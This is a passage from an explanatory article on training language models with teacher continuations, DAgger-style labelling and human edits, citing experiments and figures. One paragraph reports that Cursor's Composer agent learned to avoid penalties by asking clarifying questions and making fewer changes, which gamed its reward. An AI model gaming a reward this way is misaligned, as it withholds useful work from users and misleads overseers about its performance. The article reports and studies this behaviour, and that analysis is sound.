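Most of that gain, however, came from avoiding a mismatch in tokens. The two models sometimes split the same characters into different tokens, such as those in the tag that opens a reasoning section, so the teacher penalised text that it would have produced itself. Leaving the mismatched special tokens out of the ordinary loss raised accuracy to 40.7%, so the broader comparison added only about 1 point. It added about 5 points when training alternated between maths and household tasks. In Li, Zuo and colleagues' experiments, where the student and teacher came from the same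 original model, scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing many.

### Letting the teacher continue

A second remedy is for the teacher to take over from the student, as trainers do with agents, so that the student sees what follows from a correction. In ordinary distillation, the teacher may prefer "Canberra" where the student wrote "Sydney", but all its later labels are still for text that continues from "Sydney".

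Another advantage is that writing a few tokens itself seems to return the teacher to a familiar kind of context. In *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the teacher and the student each continue a student's response from the same point, and measured the teacher's uncertainty along both continuations. It fell steadily along the teacher's continuation but not along the student's.

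As with agents, though, a long takeover leads away from the states the student would reach. Zhou and colleagues bound the error in the training signal from a continuation of m tokens by

A/m + Cm

A reflects the noise in the teacher's choices, which averages out over more tokens. C grows in proportion to how much the two models differ at each step. The bound is smallest at m = √(A/C), so the best length halves if the models differ four times as much. The method starts continuations where the models disagree most about the student's token, and estimates a suitable length for each.

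Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, dropped the teacher's scores. On hard reasoning puzzles, the student wrote a prefix of up to 4,096 tokens and the teacher continued with up to 1,024 more. The student trained only on the teacher's part, and the updated student wrote new prefixes throughout training. Average accuracy for a 1.7-billion-parameter student rose from 3.3% to 7.8%, compared with 4.6% after ordinary distillation and 5.6% after training on text the teacher wrote alone.

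The contrast was sharper in a simulation of science experiments. The student initially succeeded in 0.12% of attempts, and ordinary distillation reduced this to zero. With teacher continuations it reached 7.5%, about half the teacher's 15.6%. A student this weak produces almost nothing worth reinforcing, so it needs to see what to do next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the continuations led to correct answers, so the student may also have trained on some that failed.

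### Training the teacher on the student's states

The teacher can also be trained in the states it will have to label. Ma and colleagues cut the initial student's responses at various points and had the teacher finish them. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final answer was correct. The teacher couldn't delete any of the student's text, so it had to learn to recover from any mistakes by continuing from the cut.

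This narrowed the gap between solving problems from scratch and continuing from student text:

| Teacher | From scratch | From student text | Student after ordinary distillation | Student with teacher takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| After practice on student text | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

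The teacher that practised on student text did worse when starting from scratch than the one with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it trained better students. A teacher should therefore be judged in the states it labels. In the last column, the teacher took over for short stretches, and the student resumed after each one. These takeovers added 5 to 6 points with every teacher, far more than the practice did. Much of the benefit apparently comes from letting the teacher act on its own advice, even when it has had no special training.

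The teacher trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter student's text also helped a 0.6-billion-parameter student whose text it had not been trained on, although by a smaller margin. The prefixes all came from the larger student before that student was trained, so they covered its early mistakes but not new ones it made later. Collecting fresh prefixes as the student changes would be closer to DAgger.

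### When people label a machine's states

Human labellers have a different difficulty, which the kart game shows. A person supplied joystick positions for images while the learner was driving. Drivers normally turn the wheel a little, see what happens and adjust. When the vehicle doesn't respond to them, they have to judge the right angle without that feedback, and may choose a different one than they would if they were in control.

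HG-DAgger, a variant from 2019, instead has a person watch the robot, take control when they think it is necessary, and hand it back later, so the labels are actions the person actually carried out. But Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TILDE* that someone has to monitor the robot continuously and operate it by remote control, which limits how much data a team can collect. The person's reaction time also delays each correction.

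Lu and colleagues tested what carrying out a correction adds, though their expert was a model. A robot arm had to recover from 12 preset errors while folding a dishcloth. A student trained only on demonstrations labelled by the teacher recovered from five. Adding teacher labels in the student's own states, without carrying them out, also gave five. Adding recoveries that the teacher had carried out raised this to eight, and the teacher itself recovered from nine. With 12 trials, a difference of three could easily be chance, and the best student also had more data. But the result fits the experiments on text, in which students learned more from teacher continuations than from scores.

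Some of the difficulty people have with labelling should disappear when they work with text. A draft doesn't change while someone reads it, so reaction time doesn't matter, and the labeller can reread the prompt, look up a fact or try several wordings. Writers also see each new sentence in place, while someone labelling a recorded drive gets no such feedback. For an agent, these advantages hold only if the labeller can also inspect and restore the files or web pages that the agent changed.

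Labelling every step would be even less natural in text than in driving. A strict DAgger labeller would have to name the next token at all 500 positions of a 500-token draft, including those after a mistake the labeller would never have made. People would find it easier to rewrite a passage, which resembles a takeover in driving. But they may struggle with the same material that a teacher model does. After several pages of unfamiliar reasoning, a person can miss an early error or accept a conclusion because it follows from the lines above it.

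## How do human edits become training data?

Many people already revise models' drafts at work. For example, a doctor fixes a draft clinical note before signing it, or a programmer rewrites a line that a coding tool suggested. If the software keeps both versions, each edit leaves a record of the prompt x, the model's draft y and the edited text y′. When the person changes nothing, y′ equals y.

### Three ways to use an edit

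Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on these records. The simplest is to imitate the edited text. Given n records, trainers adjust the model π to maximise

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x)

Training a model on the edited texts while ignoring the drafts is behaviour cloning, with the edited texts as the expert's demonstrations. If people stop editing while a text is still far from ideal, the model copies the flaws they left in.

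A more cautious approach assumes only that the person prefers y′ to y. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on such pairs by minimising the average of

−log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

Here π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before training, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edited text and halves that of the draft, then with β = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.41. Edits can also train a separate model that scores writing quality, as *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) did with expert edits.

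The remaining use treats editing as a cost. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn y into y′. Trainers fit a function f(x, y) that predicts this cost from the prompt and draft, then use reinforcement learning to minimise the average of

f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over drafts the model writes. The second term discourages the model from moving far from the reference. A cost is a single number for a whole draft, and it ignores how much each change matters. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" costs about one token, while rewording a correct sentence can cost ten.

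### Which states get a human label

Suppose a model writes this ten-word answer, with each word as one token: "Australia's capital city is Sydney, where the federal parliament meets". An editor changes only the fifth word, "Sydney", to "Canberra".

The first four words have the same prefixes in both versions. The model chose these words and the editor kept them, so imitation trains the model to repeat its own choices. At the fifth word, the state is the prompt plus the model's own words, "Australia's capital city is", and the editor's better next word is a true DAgger label. From the sixth word on, the prefix contains "Canberra", which the model didn't choose. The labels there are the model's own words, which the editor kept, but they are in states the model didn't reach when it wrote this draft.

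The edit doesn't label the state the model reached, "Australia's capital city is Sydney". DAgger would collect that state and have the expert continue from it. Imitating edits therefore teaches a model to avoid an error but not to recover from one. If the trained model still writes "Sydney" one time in twenty, it hasn't learned from the edit what to write next.

A person could instead continue from the flawed text, as in "Australia's capital city is Sydney, or rather Canberra, where the federal parliament meets". This is a takeover, and it labels the state after the mistake. Trainers would have to mask "Sydney", as they do with an agent's own turns. People at work have little reason to write such text, because nobody wants a retracted error in a finished document. Takeovers make more sense for reasoning, or for an agent whose earlier actions no one can undo.

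In a draft with several corrections, only the first follows a prefix that the model wrote entirely by itself. The later corrections are still useful because a model that has learned the first one will reach similar states without help.

DPO treats the same ten words differently. The first four add the same amount to the log probabilities of the draft and the edited text, so they cancel and DPO has no direct effect on them. It then raises the probability of "where the federal parliament meets" after "Canberra" and lowers it after "Sydney". *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) warns that rewarding and penalising the same tokens may make DPO a poor choice for small edits. The penalty is right here because the parliament doesn't meet in Sydney, but DPO would also penalise a harmless ending. In either case, it doesn't show the model what to write instead.

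### What the editor knows

Unlike DAgger's expert, an editor has usually read the whole draft before changing an early word, so the correction can depend on text the model hadn't written when it chose that word. Suppose a draft begins "There are three reasons" and then gives only two. The quickest fix is to change "three" to "two". But the model hadn't given any reasons yet when it wrote "three", which may have been a good choice. In that case, the mistake was leaving out the third reason, but the edit labels "three" as the error.

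Editors may also know things that aren't in the prompt. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 clinical notes that software had drafted from recorded conversations and clinicians had then edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. For instance, a doctor might add a lab result that arrived after the conversation. The addition is correct, but a model that trains on it without seeing the result can only learn to make up plausible results. The Mario planner also had more information than its learner, but the obstacles it reacted to were mostly visible on the learner's screen.

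Unchanged words are also hard to interpret, because the editor may have approved them or may not have looked closely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text such as its readability. Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI-written abstracts more. A fluent sentence may therefore survive unchecked because it reads well. Training by imitation means treating every surviving word as approved, and in a lightly edited draft those words make up nearly all of the training data.

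### Using both versions of a clinical note

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained summarisation models on edits that doctors and scribes had made in their normal work. They used medical software that summarised parts of recorded consultations, and they corrected its summaries without any instructions about making the data useful for research. The training set contained 1,279 records from 70 notes by seven physicians. Each record had a piece of conversation, the software's summary and the edited summary.

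SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training) first aligns the model's draft summary with the human-edited version word by word. In one example, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited version is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment marks "patient" and "aspirin" as kept, "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed, and the other words as added. The loss is −log p for kept or added words and −log(1 − p) for removed words, where p is the probability the model gives to a word after the text before it. Training on this loss makes kept and added words more likely and removed words less likely. Each of the three kinds has its own adjustable weight.

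SALT trains on both the draft and the edited text, each with its own prefixes. In the Australian example, the direct effects of the methods on each word's probability are:

| Words | Imitating the edit | DPO | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first four words | Up | None | Up |
| "Canberra" | Up | Up | Up |
| "Sydney" | None | Down | Down |
| The last five words after "Canberra" | Up | Up | Up |
| The last five words after "Sydney" | None | Down | Up |

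The last row shows a risk of SALT. The editor kept "where the federal parliament meets" as a description of Canberra, but SALT also reinforces the phrase after "Sydney". SALT therefore gives the state after the mistake a label that no person chose, and this label trains the model to continue as if it had made no mistake.

Even so, SALT did slightly better than imitation. Yao and colleagues measured overlap with reference summaries using ROUGE-1, which compares individual words. They tested each model on newly edited notes and on the older dataset that the original model had trained on:

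| Further training | Edited notes | Older dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | not comparable | 36.07 |
| Imitating the edits | 57.77 | 34.27 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 34.79 |
| Imitating the edits and older summaries | 59.57 | 35.55 |
| SALT on both | 60.43 | 36.26 |

The original model has no score on the edited notes because the reference texts are edits of its own drafts, which would give it an unfair advantage. Adding older data helped more than switching from imitation to SALT did. As with DAgger's pooled dataset, the old examples kept new corrections from displacing what the model had already learned. For those examples, Yao and colleagues treated summaries that people had written from scratch as if they were edits of the model's drafts. These "imitation edits" need no new human work, but about 46% of their tokens counted as changed, compared with 6% for the real edits.

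SALT's effect on individual words was mixed. Compared with imitation, it produced about 5% fewer of the words that users had deleted, but also about 7% fewer of the words they had added.

Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2, which hadn't written the drafts. SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, imitation 0.381, and DPO 0.379 or 0.372 depending on β. They suspect that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft when only a few words were wrong. The differences are small, and the models were small even for 2023.

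### Correcting descriptions of images

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators rewrote any segment of a model's image description that didn't match the picture. They corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, followed by positions and numbers. Only the first correction in each response, or about 38% of the total, follows text that the model wrote by itself.

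Yu and colleagues used a version of DPO that gives corrected segments more weight. In place of a text's ordinary log probability, it uses

[ Σ log p over unchanged tokens + γ Σ log p over corrected tokens ] / N

where γ is greater than 1 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If one token in ten is a correction and γ is 5, that token carries 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

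People then judged the model's answers to 146 prompts. The share of answers that described a nonexistent object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any kind of invented detail fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The rates were 37.7% and 72.6% for a rival model trained on 10,000 human comparisons of whole answers, though it started from a different base model. The corrections don't account for all of the improvement, because the recipe included two other changes. It added further training on visual questions with human answers, which Yu and colleagues found reduces invention significantly on its own, and it left the training images uncropped, because cropping can cut out objects that the text mentions.

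### Edits from tools in daily use

More recent studies use much larger collections of edits and show how much of that data is unsuitable for direct imitation. Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on edits its input doesn't support. Real clinical edits are private, so the researchers simulated them. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from patient records, and GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the simulated edits and judged all of them reasonable.

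Imitating the raw edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. For Qwen2.5-7B, a score for shared medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an accuracy rating on a five-point scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The other two models' scores changed in the same directions.

To fix this, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to split each edit into its smallest separate changes and undo those that the records didn't support. Models trained on the filtered texts kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Experts compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, the original model's summary was better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. After filtering, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the original's in nine. For one of the models, the filter agreed with clinicians about 78% of the time on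 whether the records supported a change.

Programmers' edits pose a different problem because many contain no correction. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,614 pairs of code snapshots from 1,141 developers who had accepted AI suggestions in their editor. The developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits only deleted the suggestion. A deletion shows that the developer didn't want the suggestion, but gives no better action to learn. In 36% of cases, the developer had written less than 5% of the final code. The data therefore contain far fewer human labels than records.

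Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, avoids the need for a corrected text by training on whether users accept a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and staying silent 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

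0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The tool handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version and collect data from it within two hours. This repeats DAgger's collection of fresh states on a huge scale, but the user's response shrinks to a single number. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

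Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a comparison on live users, the agent's changes stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because the reward couldn't penalise code the agent hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer changes and adjusted the reward. Any training that penalises edits has to guard against the same problem, since a model can avoid corrections by writing less.

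### One correction for many drafts

Models write far more drafts than people will ever correct, so it would help if a single edit could improve many of them. One way is to work out the general preference behind an edit. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call this framework PRELUDE, and their algorithm for it is CIPHER:

1. When a user makes a substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points".
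2. The system stores the description along with a numerical summary of the request.
3. When a new request arrives, the system retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier requests, and the model merges them into one.
4. The system adds the merged description to the prompt, and the model writes its draft.

If the user barely changes a draft, the system stores the description it has just used, since it seems to have worked.

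Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the source of the text, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and tweets with emojis for abstracts of research papers. CIPHER needed less editing in total than the other learning methods tested. The test suits the method, though, because each hidden preference was a short description. Many corrections don't express a general preference that could be described this way. The change from "Sydney" to "Canberra" reflects a fact about Australia that would be of little use in a prompt on another subject.

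CIPHER leaves the model's weights alone, so users can read and change what the system has inferred about them. To put corrections into the weights, trainers can show the model a person's feedback and let it act as the teacher for its own earlier draft. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, describe the general method. The model answers a prompt x with a draft y and receives some feedback f. The same model then reads the prompt together with the feedback, and outputs new probabilities at every position in the old draft. Training minimises

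Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

while holding the second distribution fixed. This is the reverse KL of on-policy distillation, with the better-informed model in place of a larger one.

In one example, the prompt asks for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback, it gives a lower probability to the part that extends the range to n, even though it hasn't seen the corrected code. Likewise, a model that wrote "Sydney" as Australia's capital would probably give that word a much lower probability after reading that the capital is Canberra.

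Self-teaching also labels the state that an ordinary edit leaves out. The model rescores every token of its own draft, including those after "Sydney", so it may learn how to continue from the mistake. But the model produces these labels itself, using the person's feedback, and they can be wrong after a bad prefix, as other teacher labels can. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method in which the model writes a new answer after the feedback and trains to produce it on the first attempt. Like imitating a human edit, this leaves the state after the original mistake without a label.

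Most of the evidence for self-teaching comes from feedback that software produced. On competitive programming problems, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests, Hübotter and colleagues' method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives every token in an answer the same score. In other experiments, on science questions and tool use, the model read one of its own successful answers to the same question before rescoring a failed one. This is closer to showing it an edited draft than error messages and failed tests are. Average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

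Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used the user's next message in a conversation as feedback. If a user asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence, they might complain, and rescoring the answer in light of the complaint penalises the extra words. The training data was 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they seemed to contain feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and four other scores rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 50.7%, but slightly lowered a score for hard maths and coding prompts.

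GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers in those conversations, so the Qwen model was learning from other models' mistakes in states it might not reach itself. Self-teaching raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 46.1%, whereas training it to imitate the answers lowered the rate to 18.9%, so the improvement did not come from the answers themselves.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried training a model on a single user's conversation as it went on, with another model simulating a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers beat the original's over 85% of the time. They acknowledge that fast adaptation carries a risk, because a user who keeps pushing for unsafe answers would also be training the model.

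All of this depends on the model interpreting the correction properly, and models sometimes misread edits. Liang and colleagues gave models a piece of AI-written code and a developer's first change to it, and asked for the finished code. On 15 problems with clear answers, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. Across the frontier models, 71% of the errors came from reverting the developer's change to the original suggestion. Fine-tuning on real edits helped smaller models, but the best of them reached only 0.53, and they often made the mistake of changing nothing after the developer's first edit. A self-teacher that misread an edit and favored the original draft would reinforce the words the person had removed.

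## How much of the model's draft survives a human edit?

A model trained on edited text learns from the words the editor kept as well as the ones they changed, so it matters how much and in which direction a typical edit changes a draft.

### An edit as a step towards a target

Misra and colleagues treat an edit as a random step. Given a prompt x and a draft y, the user turns the draft into a text y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y), which includes the chance of leaving it unchanged. Under their assumptions, repeated steps lead towards a *target policy*, written here as τ:

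τ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the drafts, c(x, y) is the average edit cost of draft y, β is a positive constant, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The target is the model's distribution, reweighted to make drafts that need a lot of editing less likely.

There are two main assumptions about users. Whatever the draft, a user must have a probability of at least γ of jumping straight to the best response, the one that the target makes most likely. Edits must also balance. Leaving out the prompt, this means

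τ(y) · q(y′ | y) = τ(y′) · q(y | y′)

If the drafts came from the target distribution, edits from y to y′ would then be exactly as common as edits from y′ to y, so editing would leave the overall distribution unchanged.

The distance between two policies is their *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never produce the same text. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the distance to the target.

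To see why, suppose users edit two batches of drafts, one from the model and one from the target. Editing doesn't change the distribution of the target's batch. In both batches, users turn a share γ of the drafts into the best response regardless of the original text, so this share cancels out when we compare the batches. Only the remaining 1 − γ can differ, and editing can't increase the original difference.

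For example, suppose a model writes a formal version of an email 80% of the time and a casual version 20% of the time. Users make a formal draft casual 30% of the time and a casual draft formal 7.5% of the time, and either change has an edit cost of 1. The average edit cost is 0.3 for the formal draft and 0.075 for the casual one. If β is about 0.081, the target is 20% formal and 80% casual, which is a distance of 0.6 from the model. With γ = 0.3, the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.42 from the target after one round. The edited emails are 57.5% formal, so their distance from the target is 0.375.

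A new model could learn to reproduce the edited emails, and users could then edit its drafts in the same way. If each model reproduced the edited emails perfectly, seven rounds of editing and retraining would guarantee a distance below 0.05. With γ = 0.05, the same guarantee would take 49 rounds.

Even 0.05 is optimistic for long texts, because the best response is one exact text and two people who edit the same page will rarely produce identical versions. Edits can still be useful when γ is tiny, but the theorem then guarantees very little.

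### Why imitation stops short

Imitation copies the distribution of edited texts, so in the example it produces a model that writes formal emails 57.5% of the time. More records make the copy more accurate but don't bring it closer to the target. Misra and colleagues' theorem for imitation therefore has two terms. The first is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of records grows. The second doesn't depend on the number of records and is roughly proportional to (1 − γ)D, where D is the original model's average distance from the target.

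Preference training can avoid this residual error because it compares drafts with edits. Out of 1,000 drafts in the example, users would make 240 formal emails casual and 15 casual emails formal, so they prefer the casual version 16 times as often as the formal one. The model's original odds of writing a casual email were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 16 gives the target odds of 4 to 1. DPO makes this kind of adjustment, so it can reach the target after one round with a suitable constant and enough pairs. The pairs also have to cover the texts on which the candidate policies differ, and DPO needs more pairs when coverage is poor.

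This calculation depends on the balance assumption, which describes factual corrections poorly. It implies that a user who sometimes changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" also sometimes changes "Canberra" to "Sydney". In the email example, the 15 edits in the less common direction determine where DPO should stop. If users only made formal emails casual, every pair would favour the casual version, and DPO would keep raising its probability towards 100%, which is fine for a fact such as the capital of Australia but not for a matter of style.

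### Text that people would leave alone

Even a model that reached the target wouldn't necessarily write as people do. When two texts have the same edit cost, the target keeps the ratio between their original probabilities. Suppose a model opens emails with "I hope this message finds you well" fifty times as often as with "Hi", and users leave both unchanged. The first opening will still be fifty times as likely under the target, even if users would almost never write it.

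Edit cost depends on how much people change, and people consider the effort of editing when they decide what to change. Someone may keep an adequate paragraph because rewriting it would take ten minutes, even if they would have written a quite different one. Minimizing edit cost therefore targets text that users would leave alone, which may not be the text they would have written.

### Strong and weak editors

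Misra and colleagues tested their theory on the summary and email tasks that Gao and colleagues designed, in which a simulated user has hidden preferences about style. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen3-32B simulated the user. A strong editor revised each draft to meet all the preferences on a list, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". A weak editor applied only some of them each time. Both editors have the same ideal text, but the weak editor has a lower γ.

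The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from each kind of editor. In the test, the strong editor revised 200 new drafts. The cost is the number of changed tokens divided by the length of the draft, so it can exceed 1:

| Training | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
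| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation reduced the editing that summaries needed by over 40% when the edits were strong. It hardly helped when they were weak, although that result varied a lot between runs (0.93 ± 0.19). DPO was less sensitive to the editor on emails, but on summaries with strong edits it did worse than no training. The DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repeated text before scoring. The theorem for DPO doesn't cover this failure because it assumes that training finds the best policy for its loss.

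Adding the two losses together gave by far the best summaries, but it did no better than DPO on emails and clearly worse with weak edits. The main patterns were the same when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test.

A language model simulating a human editor may change far more than a person would. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), people who revised human translations altered 52% of the segments, while language models altered between 87% and 99%. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference with 86 student essays from 2021. The students had revised their own drafts after an expert commented on them, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. They then measured the change in word frequencies, with 0 meaning no change. The students'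 revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The model that changed the least, a version of Claude Haiku, averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini changed nearly three times as much as the students did. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns.

Real people's edits may therefore keep much more of the draft than the simulated edits do. But the students were revising their own work, and people may change more of a draft written by a machine.

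### Translators who start from a machine's draft

Translation is a good way to measure how much of a model's draft survives, because a translator can either start from scratch or correct a machine's version, which is called *post-editing*. Comparing the two translations shows how the text people accept when editing differs from what they would have written without the draft.

Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared the two kinds of translation in three datasets. One measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which is lower when a text repeats itself more. The table gives the difference from translations written from scratch:

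| Texts | After post-editing | Raw machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| News, English to German | −1.8% | −3.6% |
| News, Spanish to German | −1.3% | −5.9% |
| Subtitles, English to German | −3.9% | −10.9% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −1.2% | −6.0% |
| News, Chinese to English | −4.8% | −7.0% |

In every case, editing restored only some of the missing variety. Between 19% and 70% of the machine's shortfall remained in five comparisons, which exclude the Chinese texts because their raw translation came from a different system than the drafts. Toral also measured whether the order of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, was more typical of the source or target language. On this measure, between 18% and 41% of the machine's shortfall remained in the same five comparisons. Toral called the resulting style "post-editese".

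The comparisons have problems. For the European news texts, people translated from Czech, while the machine translated from a different language. The subtitle translators who worked from scratch may have been volunteers, while the post-editors were professionals. In both datasets, the instructions asked for only light editing. The Chinese comparison used professionals and full editing, and it has the largest gap of the six after editing. A less varied text isn't necessarily worse. Toral notes that many earlier studies had found post-edited translations to be as good as translations from scratch or better, usually by counting errors.

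The translation systems in those datasets are now old, but later studies found similar effects. Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, used translations into French from the European Investment Bank, a Swiss sports organisation and an insurance company. They measured how varied the translations of each source word were, using entropy:

H(s) = −Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

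where p(t | s) is the share of occurrences of source word s that become t. A word that always gets the same translation scores 0, and one with two equally common translations scores 1. In the sports texts, "impact" scored 2.84 when people translated from scratch, 2.79 after post-editing, and 0.24 in raw output from DeepL, a commercial system.

Averaged over all the words, post-edited texts scored 1.5%, 7.8% and 7.8% lower for variety than translations from scratch. Volkart and Bouillon generated raw DeepL translations for the first two organisations, and these scored 22% and 26% lower. Editors apparently restored most of the variety, although the drafts they edited came from various systems and the translations from scratch were of different documents. Post-edited sentences stayed slightly closer to the structure of the source in all three collections, but post-editors at the bank rearranged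 words more than people who translated from scratch.

Schumacher (2025) found that students' post-edited work had less varied vocabulary and copied the source's syntax more closely, but did not differ significantly in sentence length or share of content words.

### What changes and what stays

Two texts may differ because of who wrote them as well as how. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, avoided this problem by varying the draft. They had GPT-5 translate a newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied vocabulary and natural French sentences. They then randomly gave one of the versions to each of twelve translation students to edit. The table shows how much higher the second version scored:

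| Measure | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Different words as a share of all words | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Content words as a share of all words | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Difference from the source in sentence structure | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| Difference from the source in word order | 13.0% | 9.0% |

Editing left the difference in vocabulary almost unchanged. The differences in syntax shrank and were no longer statistically significant, though with six students per group only very large effects would be. This is probably because students fix sentences that are built like English ones and sound wrong in French, but have no reason to change a repeated word, which is not an error. Traits that are acceptable individually may therefore be the most likely to survive editing, even if together they make a text recognisably the model's.

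Students also missed 49% of the 31 errors that experts had marked in the plain draft, and properly corrected only 31%. In the more natural draft, they missed 71% of the 24 marked errors and properly corrected only 15%. The students all worked on the same editorial, and they had little training in post-editing, so professionals may do better. But the result suggests that as models become more fluent, unchanged words may become even weaker evidence that the editor approved them.

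A better draft doesn't always make for a worse edit, though. Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025), in *Extending CREAMT*, had four professional literary translators work on Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, which is full of invented words. Each translated one passage into Italian from scratch and edited drafts of three others, one from each of three models. Two linguists counted how often the translators found a creative solution where the original invited one, and the researchers multiplied this share by an automatic quality score:

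| Starting point | Creativity score | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 25.5% | 116 |
| GPT-4 | 26.5% | 64 |
| A small model trained on literature | 24.9% | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 120 |

With GPT-4's drafts, the translators were as creative as when they worked alone and took little more than half the time. GPT-3.5's drafts lowered their creativity score and saved no time. GPT-4's one-point advantage means little with four translators, but the results don't suggest that a good draft necessarily makes a professional less creative. When a model failed to translate an invented word, the translators had to invent their own, which made the result more creative.

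Other research shows editors adding what a machine left out. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found that post-editing consistently moved the emotional language of machine translations closer to that of human ones, although the human translations remained the most emotional. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which covers specialised texts, human raters found the edited versions significantly better than the raw ones. DeepL's raw translations scored highest, but their edited versions averaged 84.5, below the 89.7 for edits of another system's drafts.

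### Professional writers and model prose

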